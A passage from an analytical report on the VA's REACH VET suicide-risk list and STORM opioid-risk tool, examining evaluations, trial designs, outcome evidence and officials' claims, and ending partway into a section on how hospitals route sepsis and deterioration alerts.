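The new model also uses many more predictors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary of the developers' paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, describes 650, including characteristics of the area where a veteran lives. The VA had earlier found a list of 381 unwieldy. The developers fitted the new model to records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, using ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models.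 Ensembles can handle many overlapping variables better than an ordinary regression can, but adding predictors also adds data fields that a software update might empty.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that version 2.0 finds more cases, concentrates risk more strongly and performs equitably across demographic groups. Its summary gives no figures for these claims, and the claim about equity is the hardest to interpret without them. A model can have the same AUC for women and men but flag very different shares of the women and men who die by suicide, because the AUC measures performance across the whole ranking and the VA acts on only the top 0.1%.

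Removing race should raise some Black veterans' scores relative to White veterans', but it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Area-level variables can partly stand in for race, and no change to the formula can supply the mental health records that many of the Black veterans who died lacked. Version 2.0's newest training records also predated the pandemic and were more than five years old when staff received their first list from it, which is long enough for the kind of drift seen in the kidney models.

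Harris and colleagues offered their results as a baseline for judging the new version. To make the comparison, the VA would only need to report how many of the veterans who died by suicide or attempted it in a given month had been on that month's list, counting deaths and attempts separately and breaking out women and each racial group. For the old model, the figure for deaths was 3.4 of 179.

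## The VA suicide-risk list: what happened to the veterans it flagged

The old model missed most suicides, but the program could still have helped the veterans it listed. VA researchers have twice tried to measure whether it did. They found fewer recorded suicide attempts but no detectable fall in deaths.

### What a flag requires

When a veteran first appears on the list, the coordinator assigns him to the mental health clinician who already treats him or, if he has none, to primary care or other mental health staff. That clinician reviews his record and calls him. Matthew Miller, the VA's suicide prevention director, told Government Executive that the calls have no script. The clinician and the veteran may also write a safety plan, a list of coping strategies and sources of help he can use in a crisis.

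The rules require the review and the call but no particular treatment. The VA requires much more when a clinician judges that a veteran is in acute danger and puts a high-risk flag on his record. According to GAO, the facility must then offer at least four mental health visits within 30 days, complete a safety plan within 7 days, and review the flag after 80 to 100 days. After removing the flag, staff mail the veteran a supportive note every month for at least a year. Being on the REACH VET list does not by itself trigger any of these steps. If the veteran is still on the list the next month, his clinician decides whether to call again.

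McCarthy reports how often staff completed each step at three dates. The last row of the table multiplies the two rows above it.

| Share of listed veterans | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the listing | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
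| Attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Veterans reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

Clinicians tried to reach twice as many veterans in 2018 as in 2017, and the share of flagged veterans they reached nearly doubled. The success rate of outreach fell slightly, but the larger group probably included some veterans who were harder to find. An overseer who tracked only the success rate would have mistaken the program's best period of growth for a decline.

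The monthly outreach rate in 2021 was 99%, but this presumably includes many calls from earlier months, since 72% of list entries were repeats and clinicians need not call those veterans again. A successful call also does not mean that the veteran's care changed.

In an evaluation led by Landes (2024), outside advisers helped staff at 23 facilities that had missed the VA's targets. All four required steps became more common over time, but only attempted outreach rose by more than the time trend could explain. The study had no comparison group of lagging facilities without advisers, so even that increase may not be due to the advisers.

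The staff doing this work were stretched. GAO's *VA Health Care*, an audit from 2021, warned that suicide prevention teams might be understaffed, and Government Executive (2021) reported that the teams had described burnout and a "constant deluge" of new programs. The VA's goal at the time was one suicide prevention worker per 10,000 patients, regardless of how much work each patient required. After revising its formula to reflect workload, the VA calculated that it needed 504 coordinators. It had 345 in April 2022, though officials said that case managers and assistants could take on some of the work. In 2025, coordinators complained of large caseloads even though the program had nearly perfect completion rates. Overstretched staff can complete every required step and still have little time for a veteran who doesn't answer the phone.

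### Separating the program from recovery that would have happened anyway

The VA piloted the program in late 2016 and took it nationwide early in 2017, so evaluators had no facilities without it for comparison. Comparing veterans before and after they joined the list would also be misleading. Recent suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions raise a veteran's score, so veterans tend to join when they are doing unusually badly. Many would have fewer attempts and admissions afterwards even if nobody called them (regression to the mean).

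John McCarthy and his colleagues tried to remove this effect in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, published in October 2021. They ran the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015 and found 36,604 veterans who would have been listed if the program had existed. They compared these veterans with 40,816 whom the program did list between March 2017 and December 2018. They also included veterans from each period who ranked just below the threshold, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, and whom the program did not cover. The four groups had 173,313 members.

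The method is called triple differences because it subtracts three times. For suicide attempts, the team subtracted the share of veterans with a recorded attempt in the six months before listing from the share in the six months after. The table shows that change in percentage points.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Tier just below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the program | −10 | −4 | −6 |
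| Change between periods | | | −2 |

In a simple before-and-after study, the whole 10-point fall would have looked like the program's effect. The top row shows that similar veterans had a 7-point fall without the program. Subtracting the change in the tier just below removes the effect of anything that affected all high-risk veterans in the same period, such as a new national policy. Subtracting the change in the earlier period removes the extra recovery that the highest-ranked veterans have in any period. After both subtractions, a 2-point fall remains.

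The same calculation can be written as a regression:

outcome = b₀ + b₁·after + b₂·program + b₃·top + b₄·after·program + b₅·after·top + b₆·program·top + b₇·after·program·top + error.

"After" is 1 in the six months following listing, "program" is 1 in the 2017–2018 period, and "top" is 1 for the top 0.1%. Each is otherwise 0. The coefficient b₇ is the triple difference. Researchers can also use the regression to adjust for age and sex.

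The result reflects the program's effect only if, without the program, the gap between the two tiers would have changed in the same way in both periods. The team checked this using trends in the two years before listing. A simpler design with two differences failed the check for every outcome except appointments. Adding a third difference brought the remaining trends close to zero, but they were still statistically significant for attempts, admissions and emergency visits. Even a trivial trend can be significant in a study this large, but the estimated effects are also small, so a slight trend could account for part of them.

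The team counted every listed veteran, including those nobody reached. This is the right way to judge the program as the VA ran it, but clinicians reached only about a third of listed veterans at the start of the study period and three in five by the end. The effect on the veterans they reached could therefore have been larger than the average for the whole list.

### Fewer recorded attempts

The main results, adjusted for age and sex, are below. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

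| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect per listed veteran | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | +0.31 | +0.06 to +0.55 |
| Outpatient mental health visits | +0.72 | −0.43 to +1.87 |
| Psychiatric admissions | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Days with an emergency department visit | −0.03 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Any recorded suicide attempt | −5 points | −6 to −3 points |
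| New safety plan, if none in the past two years | +8 points | +6 to +10 points |

Most of these changes were modest. The program added about one completed appointment for every three listed veterans and prevented about one psychiatric admission for every 12 or 13. The share of appointments missed fell by about one percentage point. The study did not detect an increase in mental health visits, which would have been the most direct sign that veterans were getting more treatment.

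Most listed veterans without a recent safety plan still did not get a new one within six months. The share who did was 16.8%, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the program.

The headline result is a fall of 5 percentage points in recorded attempts. Without the adjustment for age and sex, the fall was only 2 points, as in the worked example. The size of this change is surprising, because the four groups' average ages differed by about three years at most, and their shares of women by less than two percentage points. The adjustment also more than doubled the estimated effect on new safety plans, from 3.6 to 7.7 points. A cautious reading puts the effect on recorded attempts somewhere between 2 and 5 points.

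### No detected effect on deaths

Everyone was alive when they joined the list, so there are no earlier deaths to compare with those that came after. For deaths, researchers are therefore limited to a difference-in-differences analysis, which measures whether the gap between the top 0.1% and the tier just below changed after the program began.

In the 2021 evaluation, 84 of 30,288 listed veterans (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 similar veterans (0.25%) from before the program. In the risk tier just below, the rate fell from 0.18% before the program to 0.16% after it began. The gap between the two tiers therefore widened slightly, whereas a program that prevented suicides would be expected to narrow it. But the adjusted interval for the program's effect ran from 6 fewer suicides per 10,000 listed veterans to 19 more, so the results are consistent with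 a useful benefit, no effect or harm.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy repeated the analysis with more veterans and longer follow-up in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (2025). They used 266,246 observations, including veterans listed up to June 2021, and national death certificates through the end of that year. They report hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups. Before the program began, the suicide rate in the top tier in the 12 months after listing was 1.34 times that of the tier below. After it began, the rate was 1.68 times as high. Dividing 1.68 by 1.34 gives the estimated effect of the program, 1.25, where a ratio below 1 would favor the program.

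| Follow-up | Suicides | Hazard ratio for the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 904 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so the study found no association between the program and suicide, but it did not rule out an effect. At 24 months, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction in suicides of nearly a third to an increase of a quarter. The 12-month result is more discouraging, because the largest reduction within its interval is only about 6%. If the comparison is sound, a large benefit in the first year therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

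The results for deaths from all causes were more precise, with a ratio of 1.04 at 12 months and an interval of 0.95 to 1.13. But they are weak evidence about suicide, which accounted for about 8% of those deaths, so halving the suicides would have lowered the total by only about 4%.

Dent and colleagues estimated that they would need about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had, to detect a 10% difference in suicide over 12 months. Suicide is uncommon even in this group, so chance has a large effect on the counts. A 10% reduction would still be worth the record reviews and phone calls involved. With 3.4 suicides a month among listed veterans, it would save about four lives a year.

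Waiting for more data would not solve the problem. The two tiers gained roughly 42,000 new members a year after launch, so reaching 1.4 million would take more than 25 years. The comparison group from before the program can grow only if researchers also score earlier years. Its ratio of 1.34 has an interval of 1.06 to 1.69. Even with unlimited data from after the launch, that uncertainty would leave an interval extending more than 20% on either side of the estimate, too wide to show a 10% effect.

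### Why attempts might fall without a fall in deaths

Low statistical power could explain the whole discrepancy, because attempts are far more common than deaths and an effect on them is easier to detect. But that explanation fits poorly with the larger estimate for attempts, a reduction of 5 percentage points. Harris and colleagues found that 5.2% of listed veterans attempted suicide or died by it in a month, which implies at most about 31% in six months. A 5-point drop would therefore be a reduction of at least about a seventh. The same proportional reduction in deaths falls outside the 12-month interval, though inside the other two. So either the true effect on attempts was smaller than 5 points or the program prevented attempts more effectively than deaths.

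Dent and colleagues favor the explanation that people who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt. Those who die tend to be older, are more often men, have more physical illness and use more lethal methods. A call that offers mental health appointments might help a veteran with repeated nonfatal attempts more than an older man who has never wanted psychiatric care. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The VA could test this by reporting the effect on attempts separately by age, sex and method.

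The care that followed a flag may also have been too weak to prevent deaths. According to the VA's unpublished evaluations, many listed veterans were already receiving its most intensive mental health care, so another review and call might have added little. The small number of new safety plans and the lack of a clear rise in mental health visits also suggest that flagging veterans changed their care little. Low outreach in the first two years might have reduced the effect too, but Dent's larger study included later years, when clinicians reached most listed veterans, and still found no fall in deaths. Weak care does not easily explain why attempts fell, though, because it would be surprising if a phone call that did too little to prevent deaths had a large effect on attempts.

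Some of the fall in attempts could still have come from changes in recording. McCarthy's team relied on staff reports of attempts, and according to his slides, such reports identified only about one in three suicides among VA patients. Nonfatal attempts are presumably even easier to miss. According to the 2021 evaluation, closer attention to listed veterans would lead staff to record more of their attempts, which would hide part of the program's benefit. That would be true if staff became more attentive only after a veteran joined the list.

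If recording improved everywhere between the two periods, the bias could run the other way. Suppose the program prevented no attempts, but staff recorded 40% more of them during the program years than in 2014 and 2015, in both tiers, before and after listing. The earlier falls of 7 and 3 points would then become 9.8 and 4.2 points in the program years, which round to the 10 and 4 in the study. The unadjusted triple difference would be about −2 points, as reported. Nobody has shown that recording rose by 40%, and the adjusted estimate comes from a regression that may be less sensitive to such a change. But the VA introduced standard suicide screening in 2018, and staff who ask more patients about past attempts will probably record more of them.

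The fall in psychiatric admissions is better evidence that the program changed something, because hospitals count admissions whether or not anyone recognizes a suicide attempt. More complete recording for all veterans could not have produced the fall either. After the program began, the drop in admissions following listing grew from 0.72 to 0.77 per veteran in the top tier and shrank slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55, in the tier below. Still, clinicians decide whom to admit, and a clinician who has just reviewed a patient's care may be more willing to treat him as an outpatient. Admissions could therefore have fallen because veterans had fewer crises or because clinicians responded differently to the same crises.

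The program probably improved veterans' contact with care and may have prevented some suicide attempts. The evidence on deaths is too imprecise to show a small benefit and does not support claims of a large one.

### What officials have claimed

On September 15, 2025, ten weeks after Dent's study appeared, the VA's chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, told a House subcommittee that the program had identified more than 130,000 veterans at elevated risk since 2017, "improving outpatient care and reducing suicide attempts" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In his written statement, he added that the program had reduced mental health emergencies.

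Each claim has some basis in the 2021 evaluation, but the researchers reported associations, and Worthington presented them as established effects. "Mental health emergencies" also loosely describes the findings, which concerned psychiatric admissions and emergency department visits, apparently for any reason. More importantly, his oral statement did not mention that the VA's own researchers had twice looked for a reduction in deaths and not found one. Members of Congress who heard that a suicide-prevention program reduces attempts could reasonably have assumed that it also reduces suicides.

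Other remarks at the hearing encouraged that impression. Evan Carey, acting director of the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, said the VA had operated the model "successfully" since 2017, which is true if success means that staff complete the required steps. Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's chairman, called the results promising. In his closing remarks, he said he hoped AI would save veterans' lives, then cited the program as proof that technology can improve outcomes, though this holds only for some outcomes.

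David Shulkin, who was VA secretary when the program launched, told Government Executive in 2025 that he had later seen research showing that the program made a real difference "in saving veterans lives". Neither of the VA's evaluations found that the program saved lives. The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), whose scientists had helped to develop the original model, announced the 2021 results under the title *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*. The text specified a lower risk of nonfatal attempts, a detail the title left out.

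The researchers were more candid. McCarthy's slides list the "negative findings regarding mortality outcomes" alongside the favorable results, and Dent and colleagues concluded that the VA needs additional approaches for patients at high risk. The VA deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result about one of its best-known programs, but its officials could easily have told Congress about it too.

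### No outcome results yet for version 2.0

These findings all concern the old model, which the VA replaced with version 2.0 in June 2025. No study of what happened to patients under the new version appears to have been published. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the developers' paper does not mention any attempts prevented or lives saved.

A better ranking could help if it flags veterans whom clinicians don't already know, such as the newly diagnosed cancer patients who one facility official thought benefited most from the old list. It would do little if the problem is what happens after veterans are flagged, because a new formula wouldn't change what clinicians can offer them.

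An answer on deaths will probably take years. Dent's study appeared three and a half years after the last deaths it counted. At the same pace, a 12-month follow-up of everyone listed in version 2.0's first year would appear around the end of 2030. The VA can count appointments, safety plans and recorded attempts much sooner, but to interpret the number of attempts it would also have to check whether staff were recording them as completely as before.

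## The VA opioid-risk tool: a mandatory review tested by random rollout

The VA launched REACH VET everywhere within a few months, so researchers had to compare flagged veterans with similar veterans from earlier years. For its opioid-risk tool, the agency randomly chose which medical centers had to extend a mandatory review to more patients first. The resulting trial found fewer deaths among the patients covered by the requirement, but that result is less certain than VA officials have suggested.

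### What STORM scores and what the order required

The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the probability that each VA patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. Its inputs include mental health and substance use disorders, high opioid doses, past overdoses and emergency visits. AHRQ, the federal agency for health care quality, reports that the model identified nearly twice as many future cases as the VA's earlier methods. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reports that the military's health system also uses STORM and that few tools of this kind have been validated.

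Clinicians see the results on a dashboard that the VA updates daily. It shows the patient's risk as a percentage and as a category from "low" to "very high", with the factors behind it. According to the *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, it also shows non-opioid pain treatments and which recommended precautions appear in the patient's record. The precautions include a kit of naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), urine drug tests, a suicide safety plan and addiction treatment.

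In March 2018 the VA ordered every medical center to form a team of clinicians from several disciplines to review all patients in the "very high" category. The team had to consider each patient's risk, prescriptions and precautions, decide whether the treatment plan needed to change, and document the review. It could do much of this from the record without seeing the patient.

Patients counted as "very high" risk if the model estimated their probability above 16.56%, which marked the top 1% nationally when the researchers designed the study. The trial later used a lower cutoff of 6.09%, equivalent to the top 5%. REACH VET ranks patients within each facility, whereas these cutoffs treat patients with the same score alike at every facility. But if the estimates drifted upward, every center would have more reviews to do.

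### Random dates for 140 centers

*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2022) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site gets the intervention at a randomly assigned time. All 140 centers began in April 2018 with the 16.56% cutoff. In February 2019, 70 randomly chosen centers switched to the 6.09% cutoff, and the other 70 followed in August 2019.

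The trial covered patients between the two cutoffs, whose predicted risk averaged about 8%. Patients who entered this range before their center switched were controls, and those who entered it afterward were in the treatment group. The researchers followed each patient for up to 127 days, ending in March 2020, when the pandemic began to change how veterans used care. They left out patients above 16.56%, because every center had to review them throughout. The trial therefore cannot show whether reviews helped the patients at highest risk.

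Comparing all treated patients with all controls would be misleading, because the treated patients joined later. Suppose that, without the program, 6% of patients would die within four months in the early part of a trial and 8% in the later part, and that the program prevents a fifth of deaths. With 27,000 controls in the early part and 5,000 in the later part, 6.3% of controls would die. If all 12,000 treated patients were in the later part, 6.4% of them would die, so the program would appear not to help even though it prevented deaths.

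The researchers therefore used a regression that compares patients who joined in the same month and allows for lasting differences between centers:

log odds of death = month effect + center effect + patient characteristics + θ × treated.

The adjusted odds ratio, e^θ, compares the treated patients' odds of death with the controls' and is below 1 if the order reduced deaths.

### More reviews, but no fewer recorded events

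The trial had 32,197 controls and 11,845 treated patients, or 44,042 in all.

| Outcome within 127 days | Controls | Treated | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 9.72 | 5.13 (3.64 to 7.23) |
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| Accidental fall | 6.9% | 7.3% | 1.07 | 1.09 (0.92 to 1.30) |
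| Opioid overdose | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 | 1.18 (0.81 to 1.73) |
| Suicide-related event | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.39 | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.05) |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 1.04 | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

The order greatly increased reviews, but seven in ten treated patients had no recorded review within four months. Strombotne and colleagues say the wider cutoff strained clinicians and caused logistical problems at many centers. On average, treated patients received about half a precaution more than controls.

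The order had no detectable effect on the main outcome, which was having any of nine serious adverse events, including overdoses, suicide-related events, falls and car accidents. The paper reports the event rate inconsistently, as 12.2% for both groups in the text and 11.5% in a table whose counts match neither percentage. The odds ratio of 1.00 still supports the finding of no difference, and its confidence interval makes a reduction of much more than a tenth unlikely. However, more than half of the patients with an event had a fall, which a review of opioid treatment might do little to prevent.

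### How secure is the fall in deaths?

VA officials cite the mortality result, but there are several reasons to treat it cautiously. The trial's 2017 registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy*, lists adverse events as the primary outcome and reviews and precautions as secondary outcomes, but does not list deaths. Strombotne and colleagues say they added mortality after the trial began and treated it as exploratory. The confidence interval around 0.78 implies a p-value of about 0.007, which would be strong evidence for a single planned outcome. But the researchers tested eleven clinical outcomes, counting the combined one, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.0045.

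The benefit also appears only after adjustment, since slightly more treated patients than controls died. A stepped-wedge trial can produce this pattern when the program works, as the invented example shows, but the result then depends on the regression being right. Adjustment changed the estimate for suicide-related events even more, from 39% higher odds to 41% lower. The two groups had similar ages, illnesses and risk scores, so the month and center terms probably account for most of these shifts, but the published results give only the crude and fully adjusted figures.

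The size of the effect is hard to explain by reviews alone. Among treated patients, 6.9% died, and an odds ratio of 0.78 implies that about 8.7% would have died without the order. That is 1.8 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the order added about 26 reviews per 100. If the benefit came entirely from those reviews, and reviewed patients were otherwise typical, each review would have cut a patient's risk of dying by about four fifths. A review of opioid treatment could not plausibly do that in a group where 6% to 7% of patients had metastatic cancer. If the odds ratio were 0.94, the weak end of the interval, the reduction per reviewed patient would be about a quarter, which is easier to believe.

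The order might also have helped patients who had no recorded review, since their doctors could see the "very high" label on the dashboard and may have acted on it. Strombotne and colleagues suggest that changes in prescribing, or in how patients used VA care, may have contributed, but the trial did not test these explanations.

The researchers make a good case that deaths are a more reliable measure than adverse events. The VA records an overdose or fall only if the patient comes to a VA facility, and a review may bring patients in more often, so staff would record more of the events that occur. Deaths enter the records either way. The extra recording could hide a real drop in adverse events, but the increase in recording would have to be large. If the order had reduced adverse events by 22%, staff would have had to record 28% more of the remaining ones for the totals to match.

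They also point out that centers waiting to switch may have started reviewing more patients early, which would make the order look less effective than it was. Only 4.2% of controls had reviews, so this cannot have mattered much. A stronger point in the result's favor is that the researchers stopped following controls when their center switched. This left less time to record deaths among some controls, which should have made the control group look safer.

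The order may well have prevented some deaths, but probably fewer than the headline figure. A second trial with mortality as its planned outcome could settle the question, but the VA gave up its comparison group when the last 70 centers switched.

### Warning centers about extra oversight

The VA ran a second experiment with the same order. Half of the 140 centers, again chosen at random, received a version warning that any center that had reviewed fewer than 97% of its "very high" patients after six months would have to write an action plan and accept extra support and oversight. The other half received the order without the warning.

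The warning did not raise completion. Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, examined completion rates for July to September 2018 at 89 centers that had answered a survey. During those months, only patients above 16.56% required review. The typical rate was 71% at centers with the warning and 78% at those without, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 11% of centers with the warning met the target, compared with 30% of the others, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

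Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, analyzed all 140 centers over a longer period. Patients at warned centers were significantly less likely to get a review, and adverse events and deaths did not differ. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the policy had probably focused attention on patients at very high risk. Their experiment cannot support that conclusion, because every center received the policy and only the warning varied.

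Rogal and colleagues offer several explanations. Six months may have been too short, or the two versions of the order too similar. Some regional managers imposed their own oversight on every center they ran, which made the two versions harder to compare. Staff may also have seen the warning as a threat and been discouraged by it. None of these explanations has been tested, and only the last would explain why warned centers did worse.

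The 97% target was also badly suited to centers with few patients. The median center had 18 patients to review, so missing one lowered its rate to 94% and it failed. A center needed at least 34 patients to miss one and still meet the target, and at least three quarters of centers had 28 or fewer. An overseer who used this target to find poorly run programs would have flagged many centers for missing a single patient, who might have died or moved away.

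Completion was higher at centers where the VA had previously given prescribers more one-on-one training on pain and opioid safety. It was also higher where staff monitored their progress and adjusted the process, adapted it to local conditions, held an initial training session or met regularly to share lessons. These associations are weaker evidence than the experiment, since well-run centers may do these things and also complete more reviews. The team tested 68 such practices, so about three positive results would be expected by chance.

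### Harm to some patients, benefit to others

A later analysis of the trial raised the possibility that the order harmed people newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). Rastegar, in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, summarizes the results for 28,251 such patients, 8,930 of whom were diagnosed at a center that had already switched to the wider cutoff. About 1.4% of all the patients died within 90 days, and the adjusted odds of death were 1.7 times as high at the centers that had switched. The interval for that estimate runs from 1.06 to 2.87, so the true increase could be very small or very large.

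The researchers then looked at patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none in the 90 days after it. Their odds of death were 5.9 times as high as among controls (interval 1.85 to 18.58). Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, and centers may have lacked the resources to support people with a new diagnosis. A patient who loses a prescription may go into withdrawal or turn to street drugs, whose strength is unpredictable.

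The VA should follow up on this warning sign, but it is not proof of harm. The researchers classified patients by their center's status, so many of those counted as treated may never have been on the list. The order could also have changed who got the diagnosis. If reviews led doctors to recognize addiction in sicker patients, deaths after diagnosis would rise even if nobody's care got worse. The comparison of patients without later prescriptions has another weakness, because someone who dies soon after diagnosis cannot fill a prescription. But that happens at both kinds of center, so it does not by itself explain the difference between them.

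Patients on long-term opioid therapy seem to have fared better. In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) studied 10,685 of them within the trial's risk range. The review order was associated with an 11.2 percentage point drop in the share whose opioids were stopped and a 3.3 point drop in the share who died. This is evidence against the concern that a "very high" label would prompt doctors to stop opioids for long-term users.

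Both analyses can be right, because a review team might keep a patient with chronic pain on a stable dose with more precautions, and stop prescribing to a patient whose record now shows addiction. But the benefit for long-term users looks too large, as the overall fall in deaths did. About 29% of these patients stopped opioids. If the order added reviews for 26 in 100 of them, as in the whole trial, discontinuation would fall by only about 8 percentage points even if none of those 26 stopped. Either something other than the added reviews caused some of the effect, or the estimate is too high.

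Officials have presented only the favorable findings. *Medication Management in VA Health Care*, Wiechers's written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2025, linked the case reviews to significantly fewer deaths and fewer repeat overdoses. The trial found no effect on recorded overdoses, though the claim about repeat overdoses may rest on other research. That passage did not mention that the trial's main outcome showed no benefit, or that deaths were higher among patients newly diagnosed with addiction.

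### Equal scores, unequal outcomes

STORM does not use race or ethnicity, but the same score could still correspond to different actual risks in different groups. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* (2023) examined 84,473 patients with predicted risks between 4.20% and 6.09%, just below the wider cutoff. The order never required reviews for these patients, so the reviews are unlikely to have affected their outcomes much.

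Among patients with similar scores, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely to die. If the same pattern holds just above the cutoff, the list includes some Black patients whose actual risk is lower than that of White patients left off it. The pattern was reversed in REACH VET, which ranked a smaller share of the Black veterans who died by suicide among its highest-risk patients.

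Both comparisons are imperfect tests of the model. Events outside the VA may be missing from the records, and more may be missing for one group than another. Deaths are recorded more completely, but STORM does not predict deaths from all causes. Age differences between the groups explained part of the gap in mortality, and an older patient's death from heart disease does not mean the model misjudged the risk of overdose.

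The VA's own checks also found differences by race and ethnicity. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on the 2014 records of 4.2 million patients, in which the numbers of missed cases and false alarms for each true case found varied between groups. The test data lacked some of the live model's variables, and groups such as American Indian and Asian patients were too small for clear results. The VA planned to repeat the test on outcomes from 2018 and 2019, and to explore separate models or cutoffs for each racial group.

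When the model overstates a group's risk, the unnecessary flags can help patients in that group if reviews bring naloxone and better coordinated care, or harm them if reviews lead doctors to withdraw pain treatment. Overseers therefore need to compare both the model's errors and what happens after a flag across groups.

### Counting pain and lost prescriptions

None of the trial's outcomes measured pain, although Strombotne and colleagues acknowledge that opioid safety programs can lead to undertreated pain and drive patients away from care. If a review left a veteran unable to sleep or work because of pain, it would have counted as harmless unless he also had one of the nine adverse events or died.

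Reducing opioids can also be dangerous. Physician's Weekly reported on a study led by Alicia Agnoli of the University of California, Davis, which covered more than 100,000 patients on stable, higher doses. There were 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years after doctors began reducing the dose, compared with 5.5 in periods without a reduction. But doctors may reduce doses for patients they already worry about, so the reduction may not have caused all of the difference. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) judged such studies to be at high risk of bias. Its committee chose not to do its own, partly because pharmacy records may not show whether a doctor intended to reduce the dose.

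That uncertainty is a reason to monitor lost prescriptions as a possible harm, but the VA has tended to count them as progress. Wiechers told the Senate that the number of veterans receiving opioids had fallen by 68% under a safety initiative that began in 2013. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Report to the Office of Special Counsel* (2026), on a whistleblower's complaint about the Oklahoma City health system, described fewer patients on opioids and lower doses as a significant success. Many of these reductions were probably good for patients, but these measures also improve when a doctor abruptly stops a patient's opioids. The investigators reported no patient harm from prescribing in Oklahoma City, but found that staff lacked knowledge of the VA's opioid data tools more than seven years after the order.

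The VA already has the data for a more balanced count. For every flagged patient, it could record whether opioids stopped within 90 days, how quickly the dose fell, whether a patient with addiction started treatment for it, and whether the patient was still using VA care. Comparing these figures with those for patients just below the cutoff would help separate the effect of a flag from general changes in prescribing. The VA should report deaths separately for patients with opioid use disorder, because a possible increase among them was not visible in the trial's overall result.

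The records describe pain poorly. In the National Academies' preliminary analysis, 37.7% of the eligible veterans who received an opioid had no diagnosis code for chronic pain. Staff would therefore have to ask flagged patients directly about their pain and what it prevents them from doing, before the review and again a few months later. In the 2018 rollout, only 13% of the centers that Rogal and colleagues surveyed reported any effort to involve patients.

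## Hospital alerts: who responds, who overrides, and who benefits

A VA team reviewing an opioid patient has time to study the record. When a hospital model flags a patient for sepsis or sudden decline, someone who is usually already busy with other patients has to act within hours. Hospitals have tried sending the alert to the doctor, the bedside nurse, a remote nurse, or directly to an emergency team.

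### Five routes from flag to bedside

At Johns Hopkins, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) puts an icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record without interrupting the clinician. A doctor or nurse practitioner who clicks the icon can read why the system flagged the patient, and then records whether the patient currently has sepsis. A nurse may look first and pass the alert on if the patient has signs of a new infection or confusion.

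UC San Diego sends flags from its sepsis model, COMPOSER, to nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pop-up that appears when a nurse opens the flagged patient's chart. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already in progress, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. Each answer silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. The hospital chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right one in time.

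Kaiser Permanente in Northern California does not show its alerts to ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a model that makes hourly estimates of each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reads the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients, assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.

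RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, sends alerts directly to the rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse. The alerts are based on Epic's Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that the software recalculates every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a committee at the flagship hospital fixed an alert that had been too sensitive, set the top tier at 60, and decided to notify the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor. Ten more hospitals then adopted the arrangement.

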